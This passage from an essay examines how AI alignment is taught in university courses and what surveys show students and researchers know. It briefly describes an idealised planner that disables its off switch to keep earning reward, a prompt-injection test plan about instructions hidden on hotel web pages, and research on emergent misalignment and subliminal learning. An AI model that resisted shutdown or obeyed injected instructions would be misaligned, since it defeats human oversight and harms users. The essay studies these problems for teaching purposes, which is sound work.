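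The low estimate does not include the student-run class at Berkeley or any courses the searches missed. Adding ten courses of 25 students each, half of them undergraduates, would raise it to 220 undergraduates, or 0.2% of graduates.

To reach one graduate in ten, universities would have to teach 11,000 undergraduates a year. If classes were like Harvard's, which has 65 students, half of them undergraduates, that would take about 340 courses, or one at well over half of the 569 institutions in the survey of American AI programmes. Each course would also need a lecturer and several assistants who know the subject, and there are unlikely to be enough of these people soon.

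An introductory AI course can reach far more undergraduates with much less effort. A single class on value alignment in a 300-student course would reach three times as many undergraduates as the low estimate for all dedicated courses in the country. Those students would learn much less than Utah's or UMass Amherst's do in a semester, but most would not have signed up for a course on the subject.

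## Inside four dedicated courses

Few graduates take a dedicated course, and those who do may learn quite different things. In 2024 and 2025, students at the University of Toronto could study hypothetical machines that plan perfectly, Harvard students retrained language models, students at Shibaura Institute of Technology planned safety tests without writing any code, and Stanford undergraduates took weekly quizzes.

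### Toronto: idealised machines first

Roger Grosse began his Toronto course by asking what happens if AI research succeeds, the question Russell and Norvig had asked at the end of their first edition. He told students that most present harms come from AI doing what people built it to do. For example, a company creates a privacy risk just by analysing millions of customers' data. Grosse was more interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a single system that can act competently in a broad range of domains. Such a system could be dangerous in areas its designers never thought to check, and might pursue goals without human oversight.

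Since nobody had built such a system, students spent roughly the first half of the course on idealised models. One is the optimal planner, which always finds the plan with the highest expected reward. Another is universal induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives simpler ones more weight. Grosse taught them because people can often say precisely how an idealised machine would behave, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

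Suppose a planner earns 1 point a day for 100 days, but every day there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good before it earns that day's point. If it leaves the switch alone, it earns about 63 points on average. If it can safely disable the switch by giving up five days' points, it earns 95, so it disables the switch. A planner that counts only the next ten days expects about 9.5 points from leaving the switch alone and 5 from disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. With these numbers, the planner disables the switch only if it plans at least 33 days ahead.

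The second half was about language models. Students covered training from human feedback, interpretability, keeping models harmless under attack, and supervising systems whose work is hard to check. They also looked at social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as a way to handle disagreements like the one between Harriet and the colleague who has to share her hotel room.

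The University of Toronto (2024) reserved almost three hours for the class every Monday, in case discussion ran over. Students presented papers on subjects with a good research literature, such as interpretability. Grosse lectured on the other subjects, because many of their basic ideas were scattered across the internet and hard for newcomers to evaluate. The graded work was two written homeworks, a paper presentation and a final project.

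Grosse's list of past courses, which runs to winter 2025, includes the alignment course only once. The Fields Institute still recommends his lecture notes, along with material from Harvard, to students on its 2026 course.

### Stanford: a quiz every week

In autumn 2024, Stanford's CS 120 began with an introduction and an optional review of machine learning, then turned to the AI's objective. Stanford (2024) lists "Reward Functions, Alignment, and Human Preferences" as the first lecture of week 2, followed by one on how to encode those preferences in AI. Later classes covered training data, attacks on models, interpretability, conflicts between values, governance, and the trouble with talking about AI as if it were human.

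The last lecture covered scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work is too long or complex for people to check. Putting it last makes sense because students who learn in October how a reward can go wrong are better prepared to understand in December why it matters that nobody can check the results.

Attendance was mandatory, and students had a week to complete each quiz on the lectures and required readings. A third of the grade came from a final project and a tenth from the quality of two reviews of other students' work. The project could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so students didn't have to be strong programmers. The quizzes gave students a reason to keep up with the reading all term, whereas Carnegie Mellon's introductory course covered alignment only when the last homework was already due.

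Stanford kept most of this in autumn 2025. One quiz helped students find a project topic, and the last two classes became optional sessions where they could work on their projects and get feedback.

### Harvard: learning by replication

In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak (2025) explained that he would limit numbers in Harvard's course to keep discussion effective and because computing power was scarce. To apply, students from Harvard and MIT had to replicate published work on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow training task to other subjects. This "homework zero" was due on 4 August, a month before the first class, and Barak offered up to $40 towards the cost.

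Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 joined the class. The staff considered applicants' homework, interest and background. About half of those who got in were experienced undergraduates, and most of the graduate students were not doing PhDs.

The class met on Thursdays for two hours and 45 minutes, and students discussed the readings online beforehand. Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, who took the course and wrote up the first week, describe two readings with opposite views. In one essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly, as electricity did. *AI 2027* presents a scenario in which AI systems help improve themselves and become superhuman within five years. Some students objected that society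 could not adopt new technology that fast. Wang thought the scenario could still happen, because AI companies might use the systems only internally.

After Barak's lecture, a student, Valerio Pepe, presented an experiment on whether good behaviour also spreads from one subject to another. He trained a small language model on 6,000 bioethics questions, with answers that followed four ethical principles. The model's alignment score on questions about environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4. Another copy of the same small model gave the scores, so part of the rise could come from quirks in how it scores answers.

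Barak had worried that groups would not have time for these weekly experiments, but in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he writes that the experiments were working well. He adds that hearing about failed attempts may be even more useful to researchers than seeing a finished result. He calls the course a "tasting menu" because it covers many subjects that deserve a course of their own. Later classes covered attacks on models, rules for how models should behave, deception, economics, interpretability, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses.

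For the midterm, students reproduced a result from one of five papers and added a small variation of their own. Rinberg wanted assignments that were hard to do but easy to mark, and a reproduced graph is both. The variation meant that students couldn't just run a coding agent on the original code. They were otherwise free to use AI, and Harvard warned them to expect more ambitious assignments as a result. The final was a paper of five to ten pages with a poster.

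Chooi and Wang worked with two classmates on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated data. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a preference for owls passed on through lists of numbers.

### Shibaura: safety without code

Shibaura's 2024 course in Tokyo fitted a semester into seven Wednesday mornings. Its 35 students worked in seven groups. On a typical morning they had up to 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks, an hour of group discussion and half an hour to present their ideas and question one another. Tan and colleagues left out programming because the students' backgrounds varied so much. They wanted students to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and suggest practical remedies.

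The first two weeks covered machine learning and generative models. Students got an overview of alignment in week 3 and gave midterm presentations in week 4, each on a specific failure, such as a chatbot making up an answer. The next two weeks covered oversight, governance and alignment in more depth, and the groups presented their final projects in the last week. Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, the midterm for 30%, and the final presentation and report for 50%.

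Final projects were research plans. For example, a group worried that a travel assistant might obey instructions hidden on a hotel's web page could explain who would be harmed, propose testing the assistant on 100 pages with hidden instructions, and decide in advance how many failures would be acceptable. Writing such a plan is useful practice and requires no programming, but students who never run the test don't learn how often a sensible plan gives unclear results. One group went further, and its project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

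### Alignment, uncertainty and catastrophe

| Course | What alignment means | Closest topic to the textbook's theory of uncertain objectives | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Whether a system's motives match human values | Idealised planners | A main reason for the course |
| Stanford | Getting desired behaviour and human preferences into AI | Lectures on rewards and preferences | Future risks, last in the course description |
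| Harvard | Several definitions, compared in class | One paper on a reading list | One of several possible futures |
| Shibaura | Choosing the right goal, getting a model to learn it, and checking it in use | A guest talk on corrigibility | Little, with AGI listed for week 6 |

Barak taught his students three approaches to alignment. Developers can write down abstract principles, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, train a model to have good character traits, or write a long specification, like a legal code, of how it should behave in many situations. In all three, people decide how the model should behave and then try to make it behave that way. The three don't include Russell and Norvig's proposal, a machine that is uncertain about what people want.

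Harvard's closest equivalent was *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who also worked on the off-switch game. In it, the machine treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, which gives it reason to be careful in situations the designer didn't foresee. The paper was one of seven items listed for a lecture on scheming and deception, so a student could easily have missed it.

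An optimal planner usually knows its reward exactly, which makes it the purest form of the standard model. Toronto's students could therefore learn very well what goes wrong with fixed objectives without encountering the textbook's remedy, assistance games, which none of the four course outlines mentions. Shibaura's students had a guest talk on corrigibility in the same class as their midterm presentations.

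Some other courses are closer to the textbook. A University of Utah course listed preference learning and algorithmic teaching among its topics, and Harriet's choice to make one paperclip and one staple is a kind of teaching. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* emphasises formalising ideas about why a superintelligence might depart from its operator's intent. The four courses here probably include so little of the textbook's theory because they spend much of their time on language models, which developers don't train by solving assistance games.

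Grosse treated catastrophe as something to prepare for before dangerous systems exist. Stanford's students spent more time on current problems, including a lecture called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". They were also told that white men in rich countries had written much of the work on existential risk, and that their readings came from a broader range of scholars.

Barak's announcement included a chart of predicted futures from utopia to catastrophe. In the first lecture he promised to try not to be too opinionated about which risks mattered most. He listed what people in the field worry about, starting with hacked systems and ending with models that hide their intentions. When a class exercise overran in September, he postponed the material on catastrophic risks by three weeks. At Shibaura, Tan and colleagues were mainly concerned with present failures such as false answers,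 bias and hidden instructions that hijack a model.

### What the evaluations can show

Harvard's official evaluation went to 65 students. Forty-four responded, but only 35 rated the course overall. Of those, 23 called it excellent, five very good, six good and one fair, for an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Twenty-one people answered a separate, informal questionnaire. Rinberg summarised their responses with ChatGPT and checked the summary only lightly. Both surveys were anonymous, and adding 35 and 21 would probably count some people twice.

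At Shibaura, 19 of the 35 students answered. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aim for reasoning about ethics and safety, one was neutral, and two said they had not achieved it at all.

Both surveys were voluntary, and students who enjoyed a course may be more willing to fill in a form about it. The table shows how much the missing answers could change the results. The low figure is what the result would be if everyone who didn't answer had answered unfavourably, and the high figure is what it would be if they had all answered favourably.

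| | Favourable answers | Share of those who answered | Possible share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard: course excellent or very good | 28 of 35 | 80% | 43% to 89% |
| Shibaura: safety aim at least somewhat achieved | 16 of 19 | 84% | 46% to 91% |

The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range is wide. If the 30 Harvard students who gave no overall rating would have averaged a little under 3.5, the course's lead over the department would disappear. That is a harsh test, since the department's average also leaves out people who didn't respond. A bigger problem is that Harvard picked this class from a long list of keen applicants, which few courses can do.

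The workload may also have helped. Students spent about five and a half hours a week on the course outside class. Of the 32 who rated its difficulty, ten found it easy or very easy and none found it very difficult. Students were less happy with the feedback on their work, which they rated 3.59, slightly below the department's average of 3.68.

High ratings are also weak evidence of learning. At Shibaura, 16 of the 19 respondents gave a favourable answer about machine learning, 16 about applications of AI, and 16 about ethics and safety. The identical totals could be a coincidence, but students who liked the course may have given high marks throughout. Two respondents said they had not achieved the safety aim at all, but only one respondent was dissatisfied with the course, so at least one of those two was neutral or satisfied.

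Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their survey relies on students' own reports and can't show that the course caused any improvement. They didn't test students before and after the course. They still call the format effective, which is a stronger claim than the evidence justifies. The survey does support the more modest claim that a course without programming can leave many students feeling they learned something about safety.

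Students' prior interest makes it hard to judge how much a course changed their plans. At Harvard, 18 of 32 respondents said the course had affected their plans quite a bit or very much. But Chooi was already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group when he enrolled, and might well have done AI safety research anyway. Other students said the course had mainly confirmed what they already planned to do.

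Harvard's staff could have given the same short test, before and after the course, to students who narrowly got in and applicants who narrowly missed out. The difference in improvement between the two groups would have been a fair estimate of what the course taught. Admitting qualified applicants by lottery would have allowed a better estimate, though it might have seemed unfair to those with the best homework.

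Students' comments are more useful for seeing how the course affected their opinions. The students did not all reach the same view. One now considered AI safety the most important problem in the world and wanted to work on it. Another took some risks more seriously, but still thought of AI as a normal technology that would do harm through lost jobs, scams and cyberattacks. A third had learned to be cautiously optimistic.

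### Criticisms and replies

The harshest comment in Harvard's evaluation came from a student who said the course took industry work on AI safety "as gospel". The student thought much of that work was speculative and wanted far more debate, including with the guest speakers. They also complained that Harvard put almost every class on YouTube, which discouraged controversial remarks, and that the group tables made it hard for the whole class to talk together.

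Nearly the same words appear under several questions, so they probably come from one very dissatisfied person. But respondents to the informal survey also expressed a fairly strong wish for more time to question guests, and a few thought recording made discussion less candid. Still, 27 of the 29 students who answered said they felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics.

The complaint about industry relates to Barak's part-time job at OpenAI. Harvard disclosed the job in the syllabus and invited students to contact the staff or the university if it bothered them. In September, Barak admitted that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI. A reader replied that emailing strangers in AI safety often works, and another offered to help. Barak answered by listing seven confirmed speakers from elsewhere. He added that he chose guests to suit what the class had already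 covered, because he didn't want a series of standard talks.

That list and the course schedule together name eleven guests: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and three from independent research groups. Replacing someone from OpenAI with someone from Anthropic makes a course less dependent on one company, but students still hear mainly from people who build these systems. The independent speakers partly offset this, as did the readings by Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with much of what the companies predict.

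Barak's Harvard course spent a whole lecture on self-improving AI, with four readings assigned beforehand. Judging by the syllabus, the fear that courses close to AI companies would neglect the subject was wrong about Harvard. When the course ran again in autumn 2026, the guests for the class on self-improving AI included Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027* (Barak, 2026).

Harvard is not the only university with this problem. The University of Toronto's *What Now?* mentions that Grosse joined Anthropic's alignment team during a sabbatical. Universities that want lecturers with experience of the largest models will often have to accept some connection with the companies that train those models.

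It is also unclear whether someone without Barak's contacts could teach the course. Students often named the guests as its best feature, though one said the quality of the lectures depended on the speaker. Rinberg accepts that the contacts helped, but thinks a very similar course could do well with less famous researchers. Stanford's course is some evidence for this, since Max Lamparth taught 13 of its 19 classes himself in 2024. Shibaura's course had only three guest talks, and some students still wanted fewer. Lecturers elsewhere can also show Harvard's recordings.

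Rinberg is less confident that the format would suit an ordinary undergraduate class. Undergraduates did well in his course, but they had already trained a model to get in. Even in this group, students wanted deadlines and marking criteria explained earlier and more clearly, and some asked for problem sets. They also had to follow the course across Slack, a reading platform, Google Forms and a separate website. The 2026 class includes second- and third-year undergraduates, so Harvard evidently doesn't think the course is only for graduate students, but that doesn't show it would work for students who haven't chosen it.

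Stanford's format seems safer for a large class because, with quizzes and fixed readings, students know what to do each week. The projects would be the hard part. Every Harvard group had to discuss its proposal with a teaching assistant, and Rinberg kept his meetings to 30 minutes. At that length, meetings with all 23 groups would take less than 12 hours. A class of 300 would have about 100 groups of the same size, so the meetings would take staff about 50 hours, in addition to the time spent marking.

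## What surveys show students and researchers know

Evaluations of dedicated courses cover a few dozen students who chose the subject. Finding out what other computer science students have learned about value alignment requires surveys, and the results depend heavily on the question. Researchers can ask whether students have heard that people could lose control of AI, whether they can explain why, or whether they agree that it is a serious danger. Someone can agree after seeing only a headline, without knowing any of the reasons, or can explain the off-switch derivation perfectly and still think such machines will never exist.

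The 2020 prediction was about what computer science graduates would know, so surveys of how worried they are can't show whether it was right. None of the student surveys below tests whether students can explain the textbook's argument against fixed objectives.

### What student surveys ask

*Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 117 students at a large public university in the southeastern United States. All were taking courses in AI, machine learning or computing ethics, and about two thirds were undergraduates. They rated 24 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. About 67% agreed that they could explain in general terms how most AI works, and 88% that they could explain how AI can make biased or harmful decisions. Over 75% worried about the ethical impact of future AI.

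No statement mentions alignment, loss of control or extinction. This is a little surprising, because Weichert and colleagues define AI ethics as aligning the behaviour of AI systems with the norms and outcomes people want, which is close to the value alignment problem. The statement about biased or harmful decisions comes closest, but a student could agree with it while thinking of either Russell and Norvig's blackmailing chess machine or a hiring tool trained on biased data. Students didn't have to give an explanation, so those who couldn't give one could also agree.

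Weichert and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the students. Six mentioned job losses, and others mentioned relying too much on AI, false information, copyright and energy use. The paper does not report loss of control as a concern. One student complained that ethics is "thrown to the end of the course", which is consistent with the schedules at Carnegie Mellon and Wisconsin.

*Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy*, by Weichert and Eldardiry, reports on an earlier version of the survey, given to one undergraduate machine learning class in spring 2024. Students got a little extra credit for answering, and 41 of the 50 did, so the results describe that class well. About 80% said their AI courses discussed ethics, but only 52% felt prepared to discuss and mitigate the harms AI can cause. This version had no questions about alignment either.

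Other surveys cover different topics. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 28 students, whose average stress about their careers was 4.54 out of 7. In its interviews, two students were concerned about the ethics of using AI to develop AI, which is the closest the paper comes to loss of control.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, mostly in graduate computing and data programmes, to rate their concern about twelve named risks. These included autonomous weapons, privacy and bias, but not alignment or loss of control. Students then rated ten applications, such as a system that ranks job applicants, without being told what the risk was. They were much more concerned about the named risks than about the applications. Those specialising in AI-related subjects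 were more concerned than others about the named risks, but recognised less risk in the applications. Students who worry about bias when it is named may therefore not notice it in a hiring system, and they could easily miss a badly chosen objective too.

### Agreement about catastrophe

A few surveys ask students about extinction or catastrophe. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) collected 273 valid answers from students in all subjects for the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*. About 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a sentence taken from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. Few students raised extinction themselves in response to an optional open question about their biggest concerns. Of the 134 answers that the researchers sorted by topic, nine were about extinction and 44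 were about lost jobs.

Agreement was more common among the 98 students who had taken a class on AI or machine learning than among the 175 who hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, but the classes may not have caused it, because students who already worried about AI may have signed up to learn more. In the same survey, about 20% of students said generative AI had influenced their choice of courses.

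People can also agree with the sentence without being taught about alignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll. The comparison with Harvard is rough because the surveys took place nine months apart, but the voters are unlikely to have learned more about alignment than the students.

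Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public talk that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave at Harvard in March 2026. Only 13 of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk were students. The survey is still useful because people reported separately how much they had heard about the arguments and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Before the talk, the two answers were not significantly correlated.

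After about an hour of talk and discussion, people who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. The audience was unusual because everyone had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, people's agreement can change in an evening, whether or not they could explain the argument the next day.

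The largest student survey took place at the Colorado School of Mines in September 2024. Ovi, Fierro and Smith (2025), in *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education*, gave 862 students a definition of "P(doom)", an informal term for the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI, and invited them to estimate it. The 664 who did gave an average of 46.7%, with answers clustering around 21% and 61%. Because the survey supplied the definition, students could answer without having heard of the idea. They could also interpret "catastrophic" differently, for example as mass unemployment or as extinction. When asked for their top concerns about generative AI, 73% of the students chose misinformation.

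Ovi and colleagues found no significant link between a student's estimate and their group of departments. This is limited evidence that computer science courses do not make students much more worried, because the group containing computer science also included electrical engineering and applied mathematics. Over a third of all respondents had also been at the university for a year or less, too short to have reached an AI course.

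### The AI policy module

Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues surveyed students before and after teaching them a module on AI policy (*The AI Policy Module*, 2025). The first version was two lectures in a graduate machine learning course. The paper evaluates the second version, which was three 75-minute lectures in a graduate computing ethics course. That course fulfils an ethics requirement, so it attracts students from across the department, not just those interested in AI.

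The first lecture was about whether technologies embody political choices, and the second was about biased algorithms. The third covered government policy and companies' rules for chatbots, including how developers train models to follow those rules. Students then did a group assignment on the limits of those safeguards. The third lecture and the assignment dealt with alignment in the sense of post-training, and the paper doesn't mention Russell and Norvig's argument.

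Forty-four students answered the first survey and 30 answered the second. They rated 14 statements from 1 to 5, and the ratings of six changed by a statistically significant amount.

| Statement, shortened | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I worry about the ethical impact of current AI | 3.66 | 4.10 |
| The government regulates AI adequately | 2.41 | 2.67 |
| Government and companies should do more to protect users | 3.82 | 4.23 |
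| Government and companies should do more to protect society | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| I follow, or will follow, news about regulation | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| I can discuss AI regulation with friends or peers | 3.50 | 3.80 |

Students moved towards wanting more protection and also towards thinking that current regulation is adequate, which is slightly odd. The largest rise is hard to interpret because the wording seems to have changed from what students usually do to what they plan to do, and most people plan to follow the news more than they actually do.

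A bigger problem is that only 30 of the 44 students answered the second survey. The average on protecting society could have risen from 3.95 to 4.33 without anyone changing their mind if the other 14 had averaged about 3.1, close to neutral, on the first survey. This is quite plausible if the least interested students skipped the second one.

The policy module's survey also had no comparison group, so AI news during the module could have affected the answers. Its results should be read as students' own impressions and not as causal evidence, which is how *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) treats the results of the same kind of before-and-after survey in the course it describes.

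Weichert and colleagues observe that most answers did not change significantly, and conclude that a short module does not easily alter students' basic attitudes. The module might more easily have changed what students knew, but the surveys measured attitudes and confidence, not knowledge.

### What AI researchers know

Researchers have answered more direct questions about what they know. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people working in AI and got 111 responses. About 47% said they knew the AI alignment problem well or fairly well, while 33% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. For "instrumental convergence", 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. This is the usual name for the idea in Russell's 2014 essay that a capable machine has reason to protect itself whatever its task.

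These figures may be less surprising for experts given that 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard kind of probability model. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and some may have taken "the alignment problem" to mean post-training.

About 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The reverse is equally possible, because people who take the risk seriously have more reason to read about it.

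Field's survey also included an experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned passages, including an excerpt from Russell's 2014 essay, and rated the same statements again. Their views barely changed whichever passage they read, although they rated Russell's the most favourably. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But if the result holds, readers might learn the argument from a textbook page without changing their opinions, and a survey of opinions would not detect what they had learned.

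Two larger surveys show how much the answers depend on the way the question is asked. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers read a summary of Russell's argument before judging it. About 54% called alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in summer 2024 to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 4% named alignment and control, and 3% named existential risk.

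The two results are compatible, because a researcher can accept that alignment is an important problem after reading about it and still worry more about criminals using AI. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, refused to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. An open question avoids this, but asking for a single worry leaves any others unrecorded. Neither survey shows how many researchers could have stated Russell's argument beforehand.

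Even Field's results are only indirect evidence about students. The academics surveyed had a median of about five years' professional experience, so many had started work before the fourth edition came out. Researchers also learn from colleagues, conferences and papers that few undergraduates read. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer, and Field recruited some of them through a safety fellowship. Ordinary students may well know less than these researchers, but some may know more about alignment because a recent course covered it.

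### Why awareness can't be credited to teaching

All the student surveys above came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The fourth edition had come out two and a half years earlier, and a survey in that period could have compared students who had read its new first chapter with students who hadn't, when most people heard much less about AI.

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and newspapers around the world reported it. By September 2024, only 18% of students at the Colorado School of Mines had never used a chatbot. Students who never took an AI course now had many other ways to hear that AI might be dangerous.

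Suppose 80% of students who have taken an AI course have heard that people could lose control of AI, compared with 75% of students who haven't taken one. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the course accounts for only five percentage points. If students interested in AI are more likely both to take the course and to read news about AI, the course might account for none of the difference.

Asking students where they first heard of the value alignment problem helps only a little, because people forget where they learned things. A student who saw a news story about it in March and read the textbook in September might name either.

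### A better survey

A better survey would describe a case without naming the risk. For example, it could describe an AI agent that runs a warehouse with the sole objective of shipping as many parcels as possible. It would state that the software has no bugs, then ask what could go wrong and why the staff might find it hard to correct. Graders who don't know which courses a student has taken would look for three points: the objective leaves out things people care about, a more capable machine can do more damage, and the machine has reason to avoid being switched off.

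The next question would ask how the designers could give the agent a reason to accept being switched off. Russell and Norvig's answer is to make the agent uncertain about what people want. News stories about AI rarely explain this, so a student who gives that answer probably got it from Russell's work, though perhaps from *Human Compatible* or a lecture rather than the textbook. The survey would then ask which terms students had heard of, and would include an invented term to identify those who claim to know every term. Questions about agreement would come last so that they couldn't reveal the answers to earlier questions.

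To measure the effect of teaching, a university with many sections of an introductory AI course could randomly choose half of them to read the textbook's pages on uncertain objectives and spend a class on the topic. All students would take the test at the start of term, at the end, and a year later, and the other sections would get the same reading and class only after the last test. Suppose the share of students who can explain the problem rises from 20% to 50% in the first group and from 20% to 28% in the second. Teaching would then account for 22 points of the first group's 30-point gain, and the news and other influences for the remaining 8.

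Such a study would need about 290 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%, and more if sections differed much from one another. Students might also share what they had learned with friends in other sections, which would make the teaching look less effective than it was.

The experiment would show what teaching can do, but not how much of that teaching has reached graduates. To measure its reach, researchers would need to test a random sample of final-year students at many universities, preferably in a required class so that the results don't depend on volunteers. They would also need to know which AI course each student took, in which term, and whether it assigned the textbook's pages. The fairest comparisons would be between consecutive terms of the same course in which one lecturer assigned the pages and the next did not, because both groups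 would have seen much the same news.

Suppose 15% of students whose course assigned the pages gave the answer about uncertainty, compared with 3% of similar students whose course did not. If 10% of all graduates had taken a course that assigned the pages, about 1.2% of all graduates would know the answer because of the textbook.
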